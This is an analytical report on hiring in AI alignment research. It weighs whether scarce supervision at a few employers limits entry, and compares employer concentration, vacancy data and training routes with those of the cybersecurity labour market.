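# Employer concentration and absorptive capacity in alignment hiring

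## The claim and the terms it uses

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and working out how governments should regulate them. Few organisations employ alignment researchers, and far more people apply to enter the field each year than get in.

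One reading of this is that most applicants aren't good enough yet, and that the field will grow as fast as someone can train them. Another is that employers can supervise, manage and pay for only so many newcomers a year, so the number of applicants makes little difference. If that is right, a program that trains another hundred applicants mostly adds to the number of people waiting for jobs.

### Who hires, and how people get in

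Four kinds of organisation do most of the hiring. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their alignment teams are much smaller than the staffs who build and sell their products. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR are funded largely by donations. University groups are professors with their doctoral students and postdocs. People in the field also use "university group" for a student club that discusses AI risk, but those clubs don't employ researchers. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI or research its risks, and the best known is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Before hiring, a nonprofit may have to wait for a grant, a lab team for permission to add a position, and an institute for a candidate's security clearance.

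People usually enter the field by taking a course, then a fellowship, then a job. The course may be online, like those of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, or a reading group at a university. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid program in which the participant does research or policy work under a mentor. For example, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* offered up to 15 people full-time paid places in Harvard Square from February 2 to April 10. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviews what people in the field had published about hiring over roughly three years. Zurek describes fellowships as the default entry for researchers and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a research fellowship in 2026. By her own count, unpublished when she wrote, many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

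*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes several careers that loosely follow this pattern. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group at Harvard, did the MATS fellowship (one of the most prestigious) at Redwood Research, and was then hired there. Neel Nanda did three internships in a row before joining Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn founded a new employer, Apollo Research, after MATS. His case complicates the argument later in this report.

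### What makes a constraint binding

The term "binding constraint" comes from economics, where it has a strict meaning. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) aims to help governments choose which of many possible reforms to try first. It assigns each distortion in an economy a multiplier, which measures how much welfare would rise if the government eased that distortion slightly, leaving aside knock-on effects. A constraint that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. Since nobody can list every distortion or work out all the interactions, the paper advises reformers to target the distortion with the largest multiplier they can find.

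Carried over to hiring, an input is the binding constraint if a little more of it would put more researchers to work, while more of the other inputs would not, or would hardly do so. Suppose that in one year 100 acceptable people apply for alignment jobs, senior staff have time to supervise 20 newcomers, and employers have money for 40. Every hire takes a person, a share of a supervisor's time and a salary, so the number of hires H is the smallest of the three amounts:

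H = min(applicants, supervision, money) = min(100, 20, 40) = 20

Training another 50 applicants or raising money for another 30 salaries would leave H at 20. Finding supervision for one more person would raise H to 21, and H would keep rising with supervision until it reached 40. At that point the money would also run out, and hiring would grow only if both money and supervision grew.

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a lasting imbalance in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the going wage and conditions. In the example, there is no shortage of applicants, since five people compete for each post. There may or may not be a shortage of supervisors. If pay for senior researchers has risen until every employer has as many as it wants to hire at that wage, there is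 no longer a shortage of them by this definition, but supervision still caps hiring at 20.

Nobody would be hired if there were no applicants, but the question here is what one more applicant adds. An input can be indispensable in total and still add nothing at the margin. Hausmann and his co-authors give a parallel case in which a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms have little they want to invest in. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) applies the same logic to skills, arguing that they limit growth only when they are scarcer than the things skilled people need to work with.

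The formula with the minimum is too strict because it doesn't allow one input to substitute for another. In practice, money can buy some supervision. An employer can pay a senior researcher to drop other work, or hire a research manager, who guides researchers' planning and progress without necessarily setting the research agenda. If one extra place of supervision costs as much as one junior salary, employers in the example can spend half of their 20 salaries' worth of idle money on ten more places and half on ten more juniors, which brings hires to 30. After that, money and supervision both limit hiring, while more applicants still make no difference. Employers can make one more hire if they get either two more salaries' worth of money or two more places of supervision that someone else provides free.

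Employers can hire more people if some applicants need less guidance. Suppose that ten of the 100 need only half the usual amount. Employers hire those ten first, which uses five of the 20 places and leaves fifteen for ordinary applicants, so they hire 25 people instead of 20. A program that makes ten applicants more independent therefore adds five researchers, while one that trains ten more ordinary applicants adds none. A longer queue may still improve the research without adding researchers, because employers may be able to hire a better 20, provided they can tell who is better.

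### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the case for an employer-side limit goes like this:

1. Few employers hire alignment researchers.
2. Each can absorb only a few new people a year, because supervisors are scarce.
3. Acceptable applicants outnumber the posts.
4. Extra money does not soon create posts.

Therefore training more applicants adds few researchers.

The number of posts is roughly the number of employers times the number of people each can take on. A short list of employers therefore proves little by itself, because the conclusion would be false if even one lab could take on a thousand people a year. The premise about money rules out the obvious remedy. The argument depends most on the surplus of applicants, since without it each new trainee could fill a vacant post, however few posts there were.

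Santos and Hani offer four signs that an input is a binding constraint: its price is high, output rises when its supply rises, people go out of their way to do without it, and organisations that need little of it do better than those that need a lot. Economists devised these tests for countries, where they had wage surveys and census data. Nothing comparable exists for alignment, so here the tests can only suggest what evidence to look for.

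The claim that there are **few employers** would be weaker if a large share of each year's alignment jobs were at organisations outside the familiar names. Counting organisations won't settle the question. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) mentions about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, but its examples include training programs and a careers adviser, which may employ no alignment researchers.

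**Slow absorption.** This premise makes two separate claims: that organisations absorb junior researchers slowly, and that a shortage of supervisors is the cause. The first would be false if a lab doubled its junior intake with the same senior staff and the work stayed as good. The second would be false if a team had supervisors to spare but no permission to hire. Zurek cites one set of interviews with hiring managers, which found that the scarcity of experienced researchers leads organisations to pick people who can contribute without much supervision. This suggests that supervision is scarce. But a commenter on Kidd's essay objected that big organisations such as Anthropic and DeepMind "can consume tons of talent", and Kidd, who directs MATS, reports in the same exchange that the program accepted only 27% of those who applied to be mentors for winter 2026. Willing supervisors are evidently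 not scarce, though good ones may be if MATS judges applicants well.

**A surplus of acceptable applicants.** This claim depends on what "acceptable" means. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* separates near misses, who would have been a good fit had there been room, from people who need more training first. Only the near misses belong in the surplus, but a rejection rate includes both groups. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) repeats Boyd Kane's claim that fellowships reject more than 95% of *qualified* applicants because mentoring does not scale. That would nearly prove the premise for fellowships, but the claim is second-hand and includes no test of who was qualified. Application totals also count people more than once if they apply to several programs.

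Unfilled places would be evidence against a surplus, and Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer participants than they have room for. For policy programs, she reads this as a possible sign that too few applicants meet the basic requirements. This is probably the hardest fact to reconcile with the argument, though a fellowship place is not a job, and a program may keep places empty out of caution about quality. Santos and Hani warn of the same ambiguity in national data, where many skilled people may be out of work because employers want few of them or because schools taught them badly.

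The premise that more money does not create posts would fail if donors gave much more and alignment posts rose in step within a year or two. This is now being tested, as *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the AI safety giving of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Slow hiring after such an increase would not by itself show that a shortage of supervisors is the obstacle, because the shortage could instead be of grantmakers, which the four premises leave out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that money sits in accounts because too few people can find and assess projects to spend it on. It is even harder to rule out a shortage of money. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, counts the difficulty of disproving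 a finance constraint among the thorniest lessons of more than a decade of diagnosing what limits growth. Nearly any employer will say that it could hire more people with a bigger budget, but in the example this is true only if some of the budget can buy supervision.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if trainees fill posts and never create them. Hobbhahn is a counterexample, since he developed Apollo's research agenda and found its first staff at MATS, and he told Bergal that Apollo would not exist without the program. Kidd reports that applications to MATS are growing by half or more each year while the number of working researchers grows by about a quarter, and he names training programs and founders as the main constraints. One founder who employs twenty people outweighs many trainees who never find a post. Nobody seems to have good numbers on how often training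 produces such a founder. Zurek guesses that low tens of AI safety organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few of them achieve much.

Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks that bringing more people into the field is still so valuable that many recent hires at the larger safety organisations would do more good by building up the field instead. Her main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent named a program or organisation that her team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey with a similar result to argue that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without such programs.

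The survey is decent evidence that programs steer people, though Bergal points out its weaknesses: the funder ran it, some respondents came through the programs in question, and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. It provides little evidence about the employer-side limit. If 100 people train for 20 posts, the 20 who get them can all truthfully credit their training, but the field would still have gained 20 researchers if only 50 people had trained. To provide evidence against the limit, a survey would have to show that posts stayed empty, or were never created, where a program was missing.

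Most of the available figures, including nearly all of those above, describe AI safety as a whole. Zurek cautions that sources on hiring often don't define "research", which may include legal and policy work, and that her review relies heavily on MATS and its director for topics other than grantmaking. Pooling the data can mislead in either direction. She finds that operations jobs are among the hardest in the field to fill, so combining them with alignment jobs will make alignment applicants look scarcer than they are. Vacancy counts can also mislead, because nearly half of the lab positions on the 80,000 Hours job board in one analysis she cites called for information security skills, and someone who protects a model's weights from theft may never do alignment research.

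## What cybersecurity's many employers change

If newcomers struggle to enter alignment research because so few organisations hire, they should have an easier time in a comparable field with thousands of employers. Cybersecurity is a natural test because it is technical, it has long had a reputation for being short of people, and almost any large organisation needs some of it.

### Who hires security staff

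Firms that sell security products or services are the easiest employers to count. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) reports 2,603 of them in the UK, with the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff. Most security workers probably work elsewhere, in banks, hospitals, government departments and other organisations that need security but don't sell it. For 2024, the government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) gives about 143,000 people in security roles across the whole economy, while its *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2025* (2025) gives 67,300 at security firms, which is less than half. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a count of people and the second is in full-time equivalents.

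Nobody seems to have counted these other employers. The best indication of their variety is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 security workers by a nonprofit that certifies them. Of the respondents, 22% worked in IT services, 11% in finance and 11% in government, and no other industry had more than 6%. Across all industries, 62% of respondents mainly protected their own employer's network.

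Small organisations hire for security roles too. Employers with 200 staff or fewer placed 39.9% of US security job advertisements in 2025, while those with more than 1,000 staff placed 47.3%, according to counts by the staffing firm CyberSN reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026).

### Openings and the supply-demand ratio

The usual source for US cybersecurity vacancies is CyberSeek, a joint project of a government education program called NICE, the data company Lightcast and CompTIA, which sells IT training and certificates. In what seems to be its latest release, from June 2025, CyberSeek (2025) counted 514,359 job listings over the twelve months to April 2025, 12% more than in the previous twelve months. The count includes related technical jobs that require a lot of security skill. CyberSeek also estimates the world's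 security workforce at 4.97 million (range 4.4 to 5.5 million) and reports a US supply-demand ratio of 74%.

The name suggests workers divided by vacancies, and Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) explains that year's ratio of 69% as 69 workers for every 100 openings. That can't be literally right, since the same release lists 1.1 million workers and 663,434 postings, or about 166 workers per 100 postings. It also gives a gap of 466,225 between the jobs employers wanted and the workers available. With that figure the sum works, provided that demand means every job employers want, filled or not:

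ratio = workers / (workers + gap) = 1,100,000 / (1,100,000 + 466,225) ≈ 70%

The remaining difference is small enough to come from rounding the workforce figure. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* supports this reading, as it explains that a later ratio of 83% means there are enough workers to fill 83% of the jobs that employers demand.

This ratio improves when employers advertise fewer jobs, even if no one trains more workers. It rose from 69% to 83% while annual postings fell from 663,434 to roughly 457,000, then dropped to 74% as postings recovered to 514,359.

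US postings have since fallen again. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) notes that 2025 was an unusually strong year and that the fall since 2024 is only about 4%. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) uses different data, covering the G7 countries, and reports that demand grew by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they cover different places and months, but they are a good reason not to rely on any single count of advertisements.

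### Why a workforce gap is not a number of vacancies

The field's best-known figure is much larger than any of these. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that in 2024 ISC2 put the world's active security workforce at 5.5 million and the workforce gap at 4.8 million. ISC2 calculated the gap by subtracting the number of professionals already working from the number that respondents said their organisations needed to be properly secure.

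An organisation can need people in this sense without the money to hire them. A bank might have 20 security staff, a budget for 22, and a security chief who thinks it needs 35. Its gap would be 15, but only two of those jobs would be open to applicants. The measure also leaves out the going wage, so it doesn't show a shortage in Barnow's sense.

The British government's estimate is far smaller. The UK government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025) defines the gap as the shortfall between the people the workforce needs and the people entering it, and shows a fall from 14,100 to about 3,800. Relative to the number of people at work, the estimates differ by a factor of about thirty:

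| Estimate | Gap | People at work | Gap relative to people at work | How the gap is defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, world, 2024 | 4.8 million | 5.5 million | 87% | Staff that respondents say they need, minus active workers |
| Lightcast, US, 2023 | 466,225 | 1.1 million | 42% | Jobs that employers want, minus available workers |
| UK government, UK, 2024 | about 3,800 | about 143,000 | 3% | People needed, minus people entering |

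Britain's figure appears to cover one year's joiners, while ISC2's covers the whole shortfall that respondents perceive, however long it took to build up. The gap between the two figures surely doesn't mean that Britain is thirty times better supplied than the world as a whole.

ISC2 published no estimate of the workforce gap in 2025, explaining that respondents now rank a lack of skills as a bigger problem than a lack of people. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) makes a similar argument, based on about 1,000 respondents, 60% of whom said their teams lacked the right skills. ISC2 sells certificates and SANS sells courses, so both stand to gain from this conclusion, though it may still be correct. As of early December 2026, ISC2 does not appear to have published a new edition of its study.

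In the 2025 edition, 33% of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately. Asked why their teams were missing skills, 30% said they couldn't find people who had them, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said they could find the right people but not afford them. In terms of the earlier formula, the supply of applicants limits hiring at some employers and money limits it at others. Training more people would help the first group but do little for the second, a difference that a single worldwide gap figure doesn't show.

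### Independent budgets and rival offers

The most obvious advantage of having many employers is that they don't all stop hiring at once. In the year before ISC2's survey, 36% of respondents saw their organisations cut security budgets, 24% saw layoffs of security staff and 39% saw hiring freezes. Several respondents may work for the same employer, so these figures are only a rough guide to how common freezes are among employers.

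If each of several equally large employers has a 39% chance of freezing its hiring in a given year, freezes will close 39% of the market on average, however many employers there are. The number of employers affects how much the closed share varies around that average. If n employers decide independently, the standard deviation of the closed share is √(0.39 × 0.61 / n), or 24 percentage points with four employers and about one point with 2,500. With four employers, there is also a 2% chance each year that all of them freeze hiring.

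Real employers face the same recessions and follow the same management fashions, so their decisions are correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the standard deviation is 28 points with four employers and 15 with 2,500, and adding thousands more would barely reduce it. Having many employers therefore protects newcomers much better against one organisation's troubles than against a general downturn.

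The evidence fits this fairly well. Layoffs in ISC2's survey ranged from 11% in education to 33% in cloud services, and budget cuts from 19% in legal services to 43% in agriculture, so someone shut out of one industry could look in another. Among organisations with at least 10,000 staff, 49% had frozen security hiring, compared with 28% of the smallest. But budget cuts rose across the whole sample, from 30% in 2023 to 37% in 2024, and US postings fell in 2026 in nine of the ten kinds of security work that CyberSN tracks.

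Some hiring freezes have causes specific to one employer. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, told Help Net Security that security hiring can stall when an employer replaces its chief executive or finance chief, because open posts wait until the new leadership has set its priorities. This was her guess about why advertisements for security chiefs had swung so much, and she had no data on causes. If she is right, a change of leadership at one bank hardly matters to security applicants as a group, but the same change at one of the few large employers of alignment researchers could close a good part of a year's openings.

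A second advantage of having many employers is that workers with rival offers should be able to bargain for better pay, but the evidence for this is weak. In ISC2's survey, 20% of respondents had received no raise in the past year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and only 20% had received more than 10%. These raises are smaller than one would expect in a field that supposedly lacks nearly half the people it needs. Some workers evidently do have alternatives, since half of the organisations surveyed by ISACA, another professional association, struggled to keep their security staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions*.

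Competition between employers can also make training less attractive. If one employer has a senior engineer spend a year training a beginner, a competitor can then hire that beginner without having contributed to the training. A single employer wouldn't have this problem, because its trained workers would have no other employer to move to.

### Standard roles and certificates

Thousands of employers who don't know each other's staff need some way to describe jobs and judge applicants. Many US employers describe jobs using the NICE framework, named after the program behind CyberSeek. The framework sorts security work into five categories: oversight and governance, design and development, implementation and operation, protection and defense, and investigation. CyberSeek maps job advertisements to these categories to create a common language, according to its *Deciphering the Cybersecurity Job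 Market*. In principle, a college can then prepare students for a role that many employers recognise, even if the students know no one at those employers.

Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026), which covers the same SANS survey, reports that companies are adopting both this framework and a European equivalent. The roles are still less standard than this adoption suggests. CyberSeek counted 514,359 listings, but its totals for the five categories add up to about 1.28 million, so the average listing falls into about two and a half categories. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, told Infosecurity Magazine (*ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026) that a bank still describes new jobs combining AI and security very differently from a hospital. In response, ISC2 is preparing templates for employers, which Beale hopes to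 have ready by spring 2027.

A cybersecurity certificate lets candidates show an employer that they passed a recognised exam, even if they and the employer have no acquaintances in common. Alignment employers rely more on references from people they trust. ISC2 alone has more than 265,000 certified members and associates (ISC2, 2025). The SANS survey found that certificates are becoming more important for audits and client requirements as well as for hiring, so employers have a reason to want them even when they reveal little about skill.

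Certificates, however, are a less common route into cybersecurity than their popularity suggests. Only 6% of ISC2's respondents entered the field by earning one, and the share was 7% among those aged 21 to 29, while 56% of respondents came from IT jobs. Hiring managers gave their highest rankings to problem-solving, collaboration and communication, which are hard to test in a written exam. A certificate may still help an applicant get an interview, but this would not show up in the survey if the applicant named an earlier IT job as the route into the field.

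### Who trains the beginners

Entry-level applicants often complain that employers want experience for jobs meant to provide it, and the data mostly support this. In the G7 data, only 0.7% of security advertisements had a junior title, and 6.7% had a senior one. Advertisements with senior titles grew by 65% in the six months to March 2026, and those with junior titles by 5.9%. The 0.7% figure understates the openings for beginners, because most advertisements carry neither label and some of the plain "analyst" jobs among them must suit beginners. But the AI Workforce Consortium, the industry group that published the figures, also found employers asking for senior-level skills in roles they labelled entry-level. When Cisco, its founder, asked 8,000 security leaders what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49% named hands-on experience with AI agents.

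In Europe, ISACA (2025) found that only 19% of organisations had open posts that required no experience, degree or credentials. Yet 45% said that entry-level posts took three to six months to fill. Worldwide, 38% said this of entry-level posts and 39% of more experienced ones. The similarity is surprising if many capable beginners are looking for work. Perhaps most applicants can't do the job, or perhaps employers ask for more than a beginner can have. ISC2's survey doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it mostly reflects employers' views. Only 5% of its respondents were junior staff and 3% were out of work.

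The worldwide edition of the same survey gives the clearest sign that a shortage doesn't by itself produce training. ISACA (2025) reports that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled posts. In the same year, the share of enterprises that trained staff from other departments to move into security fell from 41% to 29%. Employers had vacancies and IT staff who might have filled them, but fewer provided the training. The survey doesn't show why. Tight budgets, fear of losing trained staff, and a lack of senior people with time to teach would each produce this result.

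The last explanation has some support. A quarter of ISC2's respondents said that skills shortages had left them without the time or resources to train security staff, and another quarter reported filling roles with underqualified or inexperienced people. In the SANS survey, experienced professionals were the hardest to recruit, and time and budget were the biggest barriers to closing skills gaps. These problems closely resemble those people describe in alignment, even though cybersecurity has thousands of employers. A small number of employers therefore can't be the whole reason senior researchers are scarce or beginners wait.

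Cybersecurity has one source of training that alignment may find hard to copy. In ISC2's survey, 36% of respondents took on security duties while working in IT and later moved into a security job. Their employers could pay them for ordinary IT work while they learned, so security teams didn't have to support complete beginners. Banks and hospitals can offer this route because they run IT departments, but a new firm of five security consultants can't, even though each counts as one employer.

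In Britain, the number of cybersecurity firms has grown faster than the number of jobs in them. Between the 2025 and 2026 sectoral analyses, the number of firms rose by 20% and their staff by about 3%, which Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK* (2026) describes as the slowest workforce growth since 2018. According to ICAEW, the accountants' institute, firms increased from 1,483 in 2020 to 2,603 in 2025 and jobs from 46,683 to 69,589, so the average firm shrank from about 31 people to 27. The extra firms give a rejected applicant more places to try and make it less likely that one firm's hiring freeze shuts everyone out. But a firm that opens by hiring three experienced people from its competitors doesn't increase the number of people in the field who can supervise a beginner, and the same would be true of a new alignment nonprofit that drew its senior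 staff from existing labs.

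## How concentrated alignment employers are

The most complete public count of alignment employers is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), published in September 2025. It covers technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment research. McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount.

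### Counting employers and their staff

In the corrected version, 67 technical organisations were active in 2025, with 604 FTEs. Another 49, with about 500 FTEs, did non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. The first version gave 68 technical organisations and 620 FTEs because McAleese had listed Apart Research twice. The rows for active technical organisations add up to 604 FTEs, but there are only 66 rows, which the calculations below use.

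For most organisations, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the frontier labs, he worked partly from research agendas and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, each fewer than the 50 at UK AISI.

Readers thought many of these numbers were too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, estimated that his group had about 18 technical FTEs, while the table lists 10. He added that the table omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. A third noticed that McAleese's revisions always raise his figures for past years, and inferred that the true total may now be 50% to 100% higher than the count.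 The table also overcounts in places, because it includes a Harvard student group and training programs such as MATS.

McAleese's fitted curves show the number of technical organisations growing by 24% a year and their FTEs by 21%. At 21%, 604 FTEs would grow to about 731 in a year, a gain of 127. Zurek forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, or 16 to 20 for each new post. The ratio is rough because some fellows return to a degree or do a second fellowship, and others replace people who leave.

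The 21% growth rate also doesn't measure how fast established teams can expand. The model gives every organisation its 2025 staff in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs as far back as 2010, and all the growth in the curve comes from new organisations. McAleese's estimates of about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025 give a cruder figure of 26% a year, though he also found more organisations the second time. Kidd's figure of about a quarter a year is similar, but Kidd gave McAleese data on organisations, so the two may not be independent.

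### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure of employer concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of jobs. A market with one employer scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with 100 equally sized employers scores 100 × 1² = 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized employers that would produce the same score.

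In McAleese's table, UK AISI has 50 of the 604 FTEs, or 8.3%, which adds 69 points to the index. Anthropic has 6.6% and adds 44. The squares of all 66 headcounts sum to 11,816, so

HHI = 10,000 × 11,816 / 604² ≈ 324

A market with 31 equal employers would have the same index. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so by this measure technical AI safety is far below that threshold.

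Squaring makes the index sensitive to large employers and fairly insensitive to small ones. If McAleese missed 100 academics in 20 groups of five, adding them would only lower the index to about 250. Removing six organisations that mainly train, house or connect researchers (MATS, Constellation, LISA, PIBBSS, Apart and the Harvard student group) would only raise it to 377.

On this count, a large share of alignment jobs is outside the best-known organisations, which weakens the premise that few employers hire alignment researchers. The three best-known labs have 14% of the FTEs, and the five largest employers of any kind have 30%. About 51 organisations with ten or fewer FTEs together have 41%. But the median organisation has only five people, so growing at 21% a year would add one person in the first year.

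### Lab headcounts in 2026

Staff numbers for the labs are the least reliable part of the count, and they affect the concentration index most. The labs have had several chances to correct this. For example, in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff each of their safety research teams had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety.

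The labs also declined to give Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson any figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), reports that the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, and the column gives no breakdown for the other three companies. Mint also ran the column, under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

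That is more than four times the 85 that McAleese has for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Six months of growth can explain only a little of the difference, and definitions probably explain most of it. Glass.ai counted people working on security and on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as safety fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. According to Mint, Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. That may well be true, but Anthropic didn't give its own figure, and a company that embeds safety work in all its teams can defend almost any number.

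Putting the Glass.ai figures into McAleese's table raises the total to 892 people, 42% of them at the four labs. The index then depends on how the 254 people at the three labs other than Anthropic are divided. It is about 560 if they are split evenly between the three, about 700 (the score of 14 equal employers) if they are split evenly between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about 1,100 if they all work at one lab, which is surely wrong. All three results are well below 1,800, even though this rerun exaggerates the labs' dominance by applying a generous definition of safety work to them and a narrow one to everybody else.

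The index also gives a better estimate of the field's exposure to hiring freezes. The earlier formula assumed n employers of equal size, but it works for unequal ones if n is replaced by 10,000/HHI. No one has measured how often alignment employers freeze hiring, so the calculation uses ISC2's 39% figure for cybersecurity. If employers decide independently, the share of the market that is closed in a given year has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points at an index of 324 and 13 points at 700, compared with about one point for 2,500 equal employers. Alignment applicants are more exposed to a freeze at one organisation than security applicants are, but much less than they would be if four labs did all the hiring. The index treats nonprofits as independent even when the same funder supports several of them.

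### Specialisms and cities

An index for the whole field assumes that a researcher could work for any employer in it. But someone who has spent three years on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, may not be a plausible candidate for a job in agent foundations, which is closer to mathematics and philosophy. McAleese assigns each organisation to a category, so it is possible to calculate an index for each category as if it were a separate market.

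Interpretability has ten employers and 122 FTEs, and its index is 1,981, just above the merger line. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, has only three employers: UK AISI with 50 FTEs, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Its index is 50² + 31² + 19² = 3,822, more than twice the line. The two largest categories, research on the safety of large language models and a miscellaneous group that includes Google DeepMind, are less concentrated, at about 1,000 each.

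These figures are sensitive to how staff are classified, because McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, and all 15 of OpenAI's count as language model safety. In their answers to the Future of Life Institute, however, OpenAI lists work on mechanistic interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations, and Anthropic lists teams for alignment science, interpretability, red teaming and safeguards. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each divided their staff equally between interpretability, evaluations and everything else, the figure for interpretability would fall to about 1,360 and the figure for evaluations to about 2,500. With the larger Glass.ai headcounts divided in the same way, the figure for evaluations would fall to about 1,780, just below the threshold.

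| Market | FTEs | HHI | Equal employers with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical AI safety | 604 | 324 | 31 |
| The same, with Glass.ai's lab counts | 892 | about 700 | 14 |
| Interpretability, by McAleese's categories | 122 | 1,981 | 5 |
| Interpretability, with each lab's staff split in three | 110 | about 1,360 | 7 |
| Evaluations, by McAleese's categories | 100 | 3,822 | 3 |
| Evaluations, with each lab's staff split in three | 128 | about 2,500 | 4 |

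Evaluations is the part of the field most likely to be concentrated, because its index stays above the threshold unless the labs employ far more evaluators than McAleese's figures allow. The result for interpretability depends almost entirely on what Anthropic's 40 people work on. The index means little for a category as small as AI control, which looks for ways to use untrustworthy models safely. The table has two employers in that category, Redwood Research with 10 FTEs and Luthien with one, which gives an index of about 8,350, but OpenAI also lists a control team.

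Geography can also concentrate a market. In *Concentration in US Labor Markets* (2020), Azar, Marinescu and colleagues defined a market as one occupation in one commuting zone, roughly the area within which people travel to work. From nearly all US online job advertisements in 2016, they calculated an average index of 4,378, equivalent to 2.3 equal-sized employers. About 60% of markets were above 2,500, the official threshold for high concentration at the time. Those markets held only about 16% of employment, because most people work in places with more employers.

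The comparison with alignment is fair only if alignment markets are local too. The largest London employers in McAleese's table are UK AISI, Google DeepMind, Apollo and the company Conjecture. If all their safety staff worked in the city and nobody else hired there, London would have an index of about 3,250. By that measure, a researcher who can't leave London faces a concentrated market, though less concentrated than the American average. People who can move have far more choice. The 80,000 Hours job board labels all three big labs, METR, Apollo and the nonprofit FAR AI as offering visa sponsorship.

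Employer concentration probably isn't what makes alignment unusual, because many nurses and accountants in small American towns have fewer potential employers than an interpretability researcher does.

### A thin market

Those nurses and accountants do usually belong to a large national occupation. A thin labour market has few jobs and few openings at any time, whether or not a few employers dominate it. If 30 employers each have 20 researchers and hire one person a year, the index is only 333, but there are just 30 openings annually. A country where one health service employs 60% of 300,000 nurses has an index above 3,600 and thousands of openings every month. A newly trained nurse should have little trouble finding a post there, while a newly trained researcher might wait a year for a suitable one.

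Recent data on openings suggest that alignment is much closer to the first case. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers all 69 roles listed in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on June 17, 2026. Not all were research jobs. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years.

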